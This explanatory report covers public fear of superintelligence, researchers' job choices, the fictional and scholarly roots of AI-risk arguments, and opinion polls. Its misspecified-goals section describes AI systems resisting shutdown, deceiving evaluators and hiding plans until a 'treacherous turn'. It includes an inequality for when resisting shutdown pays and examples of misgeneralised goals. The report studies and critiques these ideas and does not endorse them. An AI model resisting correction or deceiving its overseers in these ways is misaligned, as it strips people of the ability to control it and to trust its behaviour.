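# Public fear of superintelligence and its effect on whether researchers pursue advanced AI

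## What is feared and which decisions it could change

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. Many leading AI companies aim to do so within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025. The letter calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence and has 71,390 signatures. By autumn 2026, polls in the United States had found that majorities feared such AI would escape human control or destroy humanity.

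The fear of superintelligence began among scientists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised it. The fear had few practical consequences while nobody knew how to build such a machine, but it has more now that companies hire people to try, because those people can choose whether to do the work. A frightened researcher can refuse, or can take the job in the belief that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and that careful people had better get there first. Because of this reasoning, known as the race argument, more fear would not necessarily reduce AI development.

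### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, but precise definitions differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the bar at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues set it at human level or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts, some about economic impact and others about whole professions. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people using different concepts of it.

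Definitions of superintelligence also vary. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats that definition. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would work perhaps ten times faster. A program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not qualify. They add that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, since physics and the theory of computation limit any machine.

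In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with a much lower threshold for what counts. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Much of what the DeepMind group calls AGI would fall under that ban. A researcher's signature against "superintelligence" therefore doesn't show whether they oppose something far beyond today's systems or something fairly close to them.

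A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers train models on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour out as rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended. In another experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct.

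The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both a passive form, in which people hand control over, and an active form, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for the active form: the system has sufficient capabilities, it tends to use them against human control, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

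In recursive self-improvement, each AI does the research that makes the next one more capable. It accounts for much of the urgency in the debate because it could make growth faster than exponential. If capability *x* grows in proportion to itself, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If better AI also raises the growth rate, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The solution, *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *ax*₀*t*), then reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*ax*₀). Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the origin of the term "singularity". Nothing real grows that way forever. Experiments still take time, chips and electricity, and repeated self-training often runs into diminishing returns. It is unknown how far AI could get before these limits slowed it.

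*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition includes a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses its say over what happens next.

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe of this kind their p(doom). The number is hard to interpret without knowing which event and period it covers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several from September 2026 and earlier. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put extinction at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave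 25% to things going "really, really badly". These figures concern different events, and only Hubinger's specifies a period. One person's estimates can also differ widely depending on the event. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 20% to an AI takeover but about 50% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Some estimates also assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while others allow for the chance that nobody does.

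### Three fears under one name

Axios uses "doom" as a catch-all term. Polls and headlines often go further by grouping three fears that have little in common except that they concern the same technology.

One fear is that people will misuse an AI that does what they ask, for instance to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Companies already act on this fear. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

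Another fear is that AI will act against people. A system might pursue a goal nobody intended, deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. This would not require malice or consciousness; Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other relevant capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects. Hubinger's warning reflects this fear, since it came with the admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

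The last fear is a slow loss of jobs and power, with no revolt and no single moment when something goes wrong. Employers automate work, officials rely on AI for decisions, and after some years people can no longer do without systems they barely understand. This is passive loss of control. It does not require superintelligence, and perfect alignment would not prevent it, because every system could be doing what somebody asked.

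Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their malfunctions also include invented facts and faulty code, which few people mean when they talk about doom. The 2025 open letter instead lists economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and human extinction together in one sentence of its preamble, so people worried only about work and people who expect everyone to die could both sign it.

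What researchers fear can affect which jobs they take. Somebody who mainly fears misuse can in good conscience build very powerful models at a company that guards them well. Somebody who fears that AI will act against people may see the same company as the most dangerous place on Earth, or as the place where alignment research is most needed. Neither safeguards nor alignment would do much to reassure a researcher who fears mass unemployment. The fears of misuse and of AI acting against people partly overlap, because a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, or release a highly autonomous one knowing the danger.

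### Four decisions

Fear could change whether people enter or stay in the field of AI, what kind of research they do, and whether they support a joint slowdown. It can push each of these decisions either way.

Fear of superintelligence could change whether a researcher stays at a frontier lab. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger and other Anthropic staff publicly backed the warning and kept their jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In the same week Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board, while writing that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently. The three men described much the same danger but, judging by what they did, differed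 over whether a worried person does more good inside a frontier lab or outside it. Knowing someone's p(doom) does not answer that question.

Similarly, a student who takes the danger seriously may choose another subject to avoid contributing to it, or may choose AI because the problem looks important and unsolved. People who never enter the field are much harder to find than people who quit, because they have no job to leave and rarely announce their decision.

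Researchers who do enter the field choose between capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which is meant to make them controllable and less likely to cause harm. Fear seems to be a reason to choose safety research, but the race argument supports capabilities research, since a careful company that falls behind has little influence over what the leaders build. The two kinds of research also overlap. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably is alignment work, and it also gives the company a better product to sell.

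Supporting a joint slowdown is a separate decision from all of these, because people can support one without quitting their jobs. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, which would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone can consistently work for a company in a race while asking the government to stop the race for everybody. But a researcher who fears what a careless foreign rival would do with superintelligence has reason to oppose any pause that binds only one country.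 The bill's sponsors try to address this concern with a policy of international agreements and export controls.

### What would count as an effect

It is easy to collect stories of frightened researchers and hard to show that their fear changed anything. Three kinds of evidence would help.

Counts of researchers' decisions are better evidence than famous cases. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, but it records one person's decision. Reporters find the people who leave with a public warning and mostly miss those who left quietly, or who weighed the danger and stayed. A useful count also needs a denominator, such as everyone who held a similar job in the same year.

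People should also have given fear as their reason, preferably at the time and when doing so was against their own interests. Researchers also change jobs for money, colleagues, computing power and politics, so a departure that follows a frightening headline may have nothing to do with it. The stated reason is much less credible if somebody leaves one frontier lab over the danger of superintelligence and then takes up the same work at another. Those who stay deserve the same scrutiny, since a well-paid person has an obvious motive for concluding that staying is the responsible thing to do.

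The hardest test is whether fear changes the pace of development after accounting for replaceability, the extent to which replacements do the work of people who leave. If *n* people leave, each contributing *c*, and their replacements supply a share *r* of that contribution, the loss is *nc*(1 − *r*). For example, if 100 of a lab's 2,000 equally productive researchers resign and their replacements are 90% as productive, the lab loses the work of ten people, or 0.5% of its total.

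Even that overstates the effect on progress, because research talent is only one of the inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power effectively available to AI grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Researchers at frontier labs mostly affect the last of these. If fear halved the rate of algorithmic progress, a far larger effect than that of the imagined resignations, the factor would fall from 3 to about 1.7. Total growth would drop from roughly 11-fold to 6.5-fold a year, and twelve months of progress would take between fifteen and sixteen. This calculation is crude because it treats the factors as independent, though a lab that ran out of ideas would presumably also lose investors, and treats researchers as interchangeable, though a handful may be very hard to replace.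 As AI systems take over more of the research, each human departure should matter less.

Fear also draws some people into AI development, and their effect likewise depends on who would otherwise have done the work. A worried engineer who takes a capabilities job to keep a careless one out of it speeds up development only by the difference between what each would contribute. A resignation can also affect development indirectly, by helping to change a law or persuading a company to delay a training run. The evidence for that effect would be the changed law or the delay.

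### Fear from outside and fear from inside

Researchers may absorb fear from the public, through films, news and worried relatives, or develop it through their own work. Commentators often confuse the two, which can lead them to reverse cause and effect. Axios describes the alarm of September 2026 as beginning when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. In that episode, fear spread from the labs to the public, but someone who saw only that worry had risen in both groups might conclude that the public had influenced the researchers. Both groups could also have been reacting separately to more capable AI.

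Dates can help tell the cases apart. Hours before Coxon posted his resignation, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote of asking "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). The panic that followed therefore didn't prompt his doubt. The content of a worry can also help, because a researcher who describes what a model did in a recent test is drawing on different evidence from one who repeats a general warning. Neither clue is decisive, since many people must have read about the idea in a novel as teenagers and later seen something like it at work.

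Fear absorbed from others is likely to have most influence on the decision to enter the field, because students have no experience of working in it to weigh against that fear. Fear that researchers develop through their own work is likely to have more influence on whether they stay and what they research. Public fear can also affect researchers who do not share it, if it changes what funders will pay for, what customers will buy or what the law allows.

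## Where the popular picture of dangerous AI comes from

Kelley, Yang and colleagues note in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021) that only 19% of respondents to a 2016 CBS News poll had seen none of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Far fewer people have probably read the essays and books in which scientists and philosophers explain why a superintelligence might be dangerous. Both the films and the writing describe people losing control of something they made, but they give different reasons for it. Dismissing the film plots as silly therefore doesn't answer the written argument, which many people who fear AI have probably never come across.

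### Rebellious machines in fiction

Stories about artificial servants are much older than computers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, begins its history with Homer's *Iliad*, in which intelligent attendants made of gold faithfully serve the smith god Hephaestus. Medieval European stories were darker. The scholar Roger Bacon was rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. Such tales tended to end with the destruction of the head, sometimes by a terrified bystander, and their moral was that mortals should not try to create minds.

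Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) set the pattern for later stories of creations that rebel, although its creature is made of flesh. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and destroy their masters. Isaac Asimov called the fear of such uprisings the "Frankenstein complex" and gave his fictional robots laws against harming people. Some readers have taken these laws for a safety proposal. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* quotes Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the Leverhulme project, who found it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them. Dihal points out that Asimov needed the laws to go wrong because otherwise he would have had no story.

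Most of the modern imagery of dangerous AI comes from three films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) the computer HAL, which runs a spaceship, reports a fault that does not exist, discovers that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984) a military network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots that look like people. In *Ex Machina* (2014) a robot called Ava charms the young man who has come to test her, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked in.

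The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre held four workshops with more than 150 experts to find out why so many stories look like this. Their account is expert opinion about the English-speaking West, mainly Britain, and they do not claim it is a systematic review. They give several reasons why fictional AI often has a human shape. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in their own image. Fictional machines often do human jobs. Film and television also need bodies on screen, and it is easiest to use actors.

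Stories about AI tend to be extreme because intelligence seems to underlie everything else people have achieved. If machines amplify it, they might end disease and poverty or make humanity obsolete. Whether a story is hopeful or frightening depends largely on who has control. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, found that gaining or losing control was a recurring theme in films about AI.

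Conflict also helps sell a film, since a story about a perfect world, where nothing goes wrong, is dull. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble past successes, and by 2018 the *Terminator* series was preparing its sixth film. British newspapers in a hurry used the same stock pictures, so the Terminator illustrated even serious articles about AI safety. These pressures would have produced frightening films about AI whether or not the technology was dangerous, so the films' popularity is not evidence for or against the danger.

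The Royal Society worried that false fears would lead to bad regulation and draw attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. But it also reported that some workshop participants thought public fear of nuclear power had done some good, by making the people who built reactors take safety seriously early on.

### Warnings from scientists

Non-fiction about dangerous AI borrowed from novels from the start. In a talk written for BBC radio around 1951, Alan Turing said that once machines could think they would soon overtake people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in its timeline of early ideas about the danger. Turing took the image of machines in control from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, and scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking. In another broadcast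 that year, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added a mechanism, recursive self-improvement, which he expected to set off an "explosion". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The problem of giving machines such an aim is now called the alignment problem.

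Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more hopeful. It opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later writers like to quote Good's remark that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, but they leave out his condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The film-maker James Barrat restores the condition in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good also expected the machine before 2000, in a line that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. That forecast failed, which gave sceptics reason to be wary of later dates.

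In 1998 Good changed his mind. In an autobiographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. The race argument uses the same premise to reach a different conclusion. According to You On AI's *I. J. Good*, an online profile, Good had also advised Kubrick on computers for *2001*, so a founder of the non-fiction tradition helped with one of the most famous machines in fiction.

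Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide readership of technologists with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying robot can become many. Joy also took seriously a slower danger, in which people hand over one decision after another until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He had read this argument in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before he discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

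Joy's essay is unusually frank about how he became afraid. As a boy he read Asimov and watched *Star Trek*. He also knew of the Borg, the show's half-robotic conquerors, but none of this had worried him. He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil, whom he respected and who told him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. He then asked himself why the fictional disasters had not bothered him sooner. Dixon (2000) reported that autumn, in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, that Joy wanted technologists to consider giving up some research voluntarily.

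Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned warnings about AI into a detailed philosophical argument. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a blunter book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt to its development. In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*. It describes, almost month by month, how an imaginary company called OpenBrain automates its own research and creates AI systems that do not share their makers' goals. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control,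 though only a small group holds the power.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a thriller. Its named companies, dates and plot make the danger easier to imagine, but each added detail makes that exact sequence of events less probable. A reader can reject the dates and still accept the underlying reasoning about an AI's goals.

### The argument from misspecified goals

In the usual film plot, a machine becomes conscious and turns hostile because it resents its makers or decides that people are the enemy. In the written argument, a very capable system can be dangerous without any hostility. It pursues a goal that its makers specified badly, and it resists correction because correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

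In some popular films, the AI attacks people to avoid being shut down. HAL kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* because disconnecting it would endanger the mission. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. Audiences are more likely to remember the armed robots than these motives.

The argument starts from what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A brilliant planner could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that, even if there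 are such truths, a system could plan superbly without the ability to grasp them.

Critics can accept all of this without weakening their case much, because the thesis is only about what is possible. A paperclip maximiser could exist, but that does not make it likely that a company would build one. Developers choose goals on purpose, test the results and discard systems that behave badly. To show that such a system is likely, the argument must explain why careful people would still get the goal wrong.

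Bostrom argues that an AI can do what people ask in a destructive way they did not foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives his term for this, "perverse instantiation". The think tank IEET recounts one of his examples, in which programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin.

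A machine clever enough to do this would know that the programmers meant happiness, but if its goal were smiles, neither that knowledge nor their horror would give it a reason to change its plan. The grin example is less convincing now because developers of advanced AI no longer write the goal down as a short phrase, and the models they train on human writing and feedback normally interpret "make people smile" much as a person would.

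Yudkowsky and Soares place the mistake in the training rather than the instruction. In their account, developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and an AI that behaves well during training could have any of many different goals, as with the coin-collecting agent. Much of the present disagreement is about how far the AI's goals will be from the intended ones. Developers may be able to correct goals that are nearly right. But if training produces alien goals that merely look right, the old argument holds even when nobody gives a foolish instruction.

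Bostrom argues that such a system would resist correction because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, an idea he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that no longer runs can't do much for its goal, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed, since a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself, preserving the goal matters more than preserving any particular machine.

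Suppose a system expects to reach its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running and *q* if people switch it off. Resisting shutdown succeeds with probability *s*, but the attempt itself lowers the chance of reaching the goal by *c*. Resisting therefore gives *q* + *s*(*p* − *q*) − *c*, which is better than complying whenever *s*(*p* − *q*) > *c*. With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, a system does better by resisting if its chance of success exceeds one in four, so a strong system may resist where a weak one with the same goal would comply.

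Critics dispute every term. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and that machines have no such history. This is a better reply to the films than to Bostrom, whose system would try to survive only as a means to its goal. Questioning the gap between *p* and *q* is more damaging. If the task is short, or if the goal itself includes accepting correction, the system loses little or nothing by being switched off and has no reason to resist. Bostrom also limits his thesis to goals that extend some way into the future, and he lists situations in which an agent would willingly change its own goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep a promise. Resistance is then a tendency to expect in many systems, and designers might remove it, but they would have to do so before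 the systems became strong enough to resist successfully.

The same inequality explains the most disturbing part of the argument, which is that a system with the wrong goal does best by behaving well while *s* is small. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes an AI that hides its plan until nobody can stop it, and calls the moment when it drops the pretence a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour then stops being reassuring, because a safe system and a dangerous one that is waiting would look alike. Some philosophers distrust this argument because no observation can count against it. But auditors face a similar difficulty, since an embezzler's books look tidy, and they respond with surprise inspections. Researchers can likewise test a model when it has no sign that it is being watched, or look for the plan in its internal workings, although a very capable system might detect both.

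Finally, the argument requires the system to win. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists as a separate premise that a superintelligence could take control of any resources on Earth, including people. This is the weakest part of the reasoning because it depends on factories, experiments, rival AI systems and how governments react, and a definition of intelligence reveals very little about these. Bostrom accordingly concludes only that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", while the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such qualification.

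The popular picture of dangerous AI requires five things to be true: somebody builds a superintelligence, its goal is harmfully wrong, it resists correction, it escapes detection, and it overpowers everyone. If each has a 90% probability, assuming the ones before it, the probability of all five is 59%. If each has a 50% probability, it is 3%. Two people who disagree modestly about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the danger.

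Other critics question believers' motives instead of addressing the steps of the argument. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, one critic said the debate was "really about religion", with people adding an end-of-days story to cope with being human. That may explain why the idea appeals to some believers, but it doesn't identify a false premise in the argument.

### What the British public had heard

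In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) measured how widely eight common stories about AI had spread. They surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Only people who had heard of AI answered questions about it. They read eight short statements in random order, four based on hopes and four on fears. For each statement, they said whether they had heard it before, how they felt about it on a scale from concerned to excited, and whether they thought it was likely to come true.

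| Story, in brief | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: people rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks and daily life gets easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
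| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen the country's military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Alienation: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality: AI transforms medicine and people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity: enhanced people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

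Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend and the stronger army, which Cave and colleagues classed as hopes, caused more concern than excitement. The uprising was well known, but it worried slightly fewer people than the loss of jobs and human company did. The uprising statement was also milder than its label, since a respondent could expect computers to become more powerful than people without expecting them to rebel or kill anyone. Cave and colleagues also admit that their obsolescence statement overlapped with alienation, because it mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

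Few respondents in the survey mentioned particular films. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots and 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and only two named *The Terminator*. Films may still have influenced respondents, since a question about what AI is would not necessarily bring films to mind. More men than women had heard of the uprising (48% to 39%), and Cave and colleagues suggest this is because science fiction has mostly addressed young male readers.

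About 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some said this was because the technology would advance whatever anyone did, which is also a main premise of the race argument.

### Thirty years of news coverage

Newspaper coverage of AI was for a long time more optimistic than its portrayal in films. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published from 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the period.

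The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control nevertheless grew to more than three times its 1980s level. This trend is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker voted for it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another category, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not belong there. However, they found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

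Fiction influenced even how the study measured fear of AI, since its definition of losing control gives Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples. But films alone do not seem to explain the growth in coverage, because the link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper peaked in the early 1990s, well before the recent rise. One article quoted in the study, from 2009, reports that computer scientists alarmed by progress in their own field were debating whether to limit research. Another, from 2015, describes the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Readers therefore learned about the danger partly from prominent people in science and technology, through the newspaper's reporting.

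*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes research by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that after the release of ChatGPT, news outlets published more about AI and their coverage became more negative, especially in regional media.

### Japan and other countries

Not everyone pictures AI as a rebellious machine. In Japan, according to the Royal Society, the best-known intelligent machine is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the kindly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Japanese fiction also gives its machines bodies, but it presents them more often as friends or tools than as servants who might rebel.

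Attitudes differ in the same direction. Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea like the idea of AI as a friend much more than the British do. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2019 worldwide poll in which 41% of people expected AI mostly to help their country over the next twenty years and 30% expected it mostly to harm it. Asian countries were more favourable than Western ones.

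These comparisons cannot separate the effect of stories, such as those about the robot cat, from that of incomes, employers or trust in government. How people tend to answer surveys also affects the results. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, not including Japan, and warn that Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please.

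## How many people are afraid and what raises or lowers the fear

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. At least 40% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not name AI agents as the bigger worry. Much of the fear for human survival may be fear of how people will use AI.

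The poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

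Other pollsters asked about similar fears in the same month, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a Politico poll, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% wanted a pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted development to continue. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

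*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in late September. It quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. Theusch also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. Either fear, of losing work or of being killed by robots, could lead someone to answer "too fast".

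### Who runs the polls

Some of the most quoted polls come from organisations that campaign on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter against superintelligence in October 2025, released a survey of 2,000 adults in the same month. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), describes the results as a "clear mandate" for caution. The full results are in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by Bryson Gillette, the firm that conducted the interviews.

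The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but its *New Polling* (2026) quotes an officer of the AI Policy Network saying that the results are "why we need AI legislation now". The institute's largest set of questions on advanced AI is in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), Demand Progress, another campaign group, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by" developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users, and 63% said yes. The question included frightening examples and was only about what could happen.

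Quinnipiac University pays for all its own polls, according to a Quinnipiac University Poll methodology note (2026). A sponsor's interest doesn't necessarily change a poll's figures much. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by a news agency and a research organisation, about eight in ten adults said the government should make human control of AI a priority. A sponsor's influence is easier to see in which questions the pollster asks and which answers appear in the headline.

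The table gives the main American polls in order of date. Where the question is not in quotation marks, it is a paraphrase.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2023) | 3 April 2023; 20,810 adults | How concerned, "if at all", about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov (2025) | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 adult citizens | Which causes of human extinction are "most likely", choosing up to three | 16% robots or AI, 55% nuclear war |
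| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed, after reading a description of it | 64% never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
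| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | How concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

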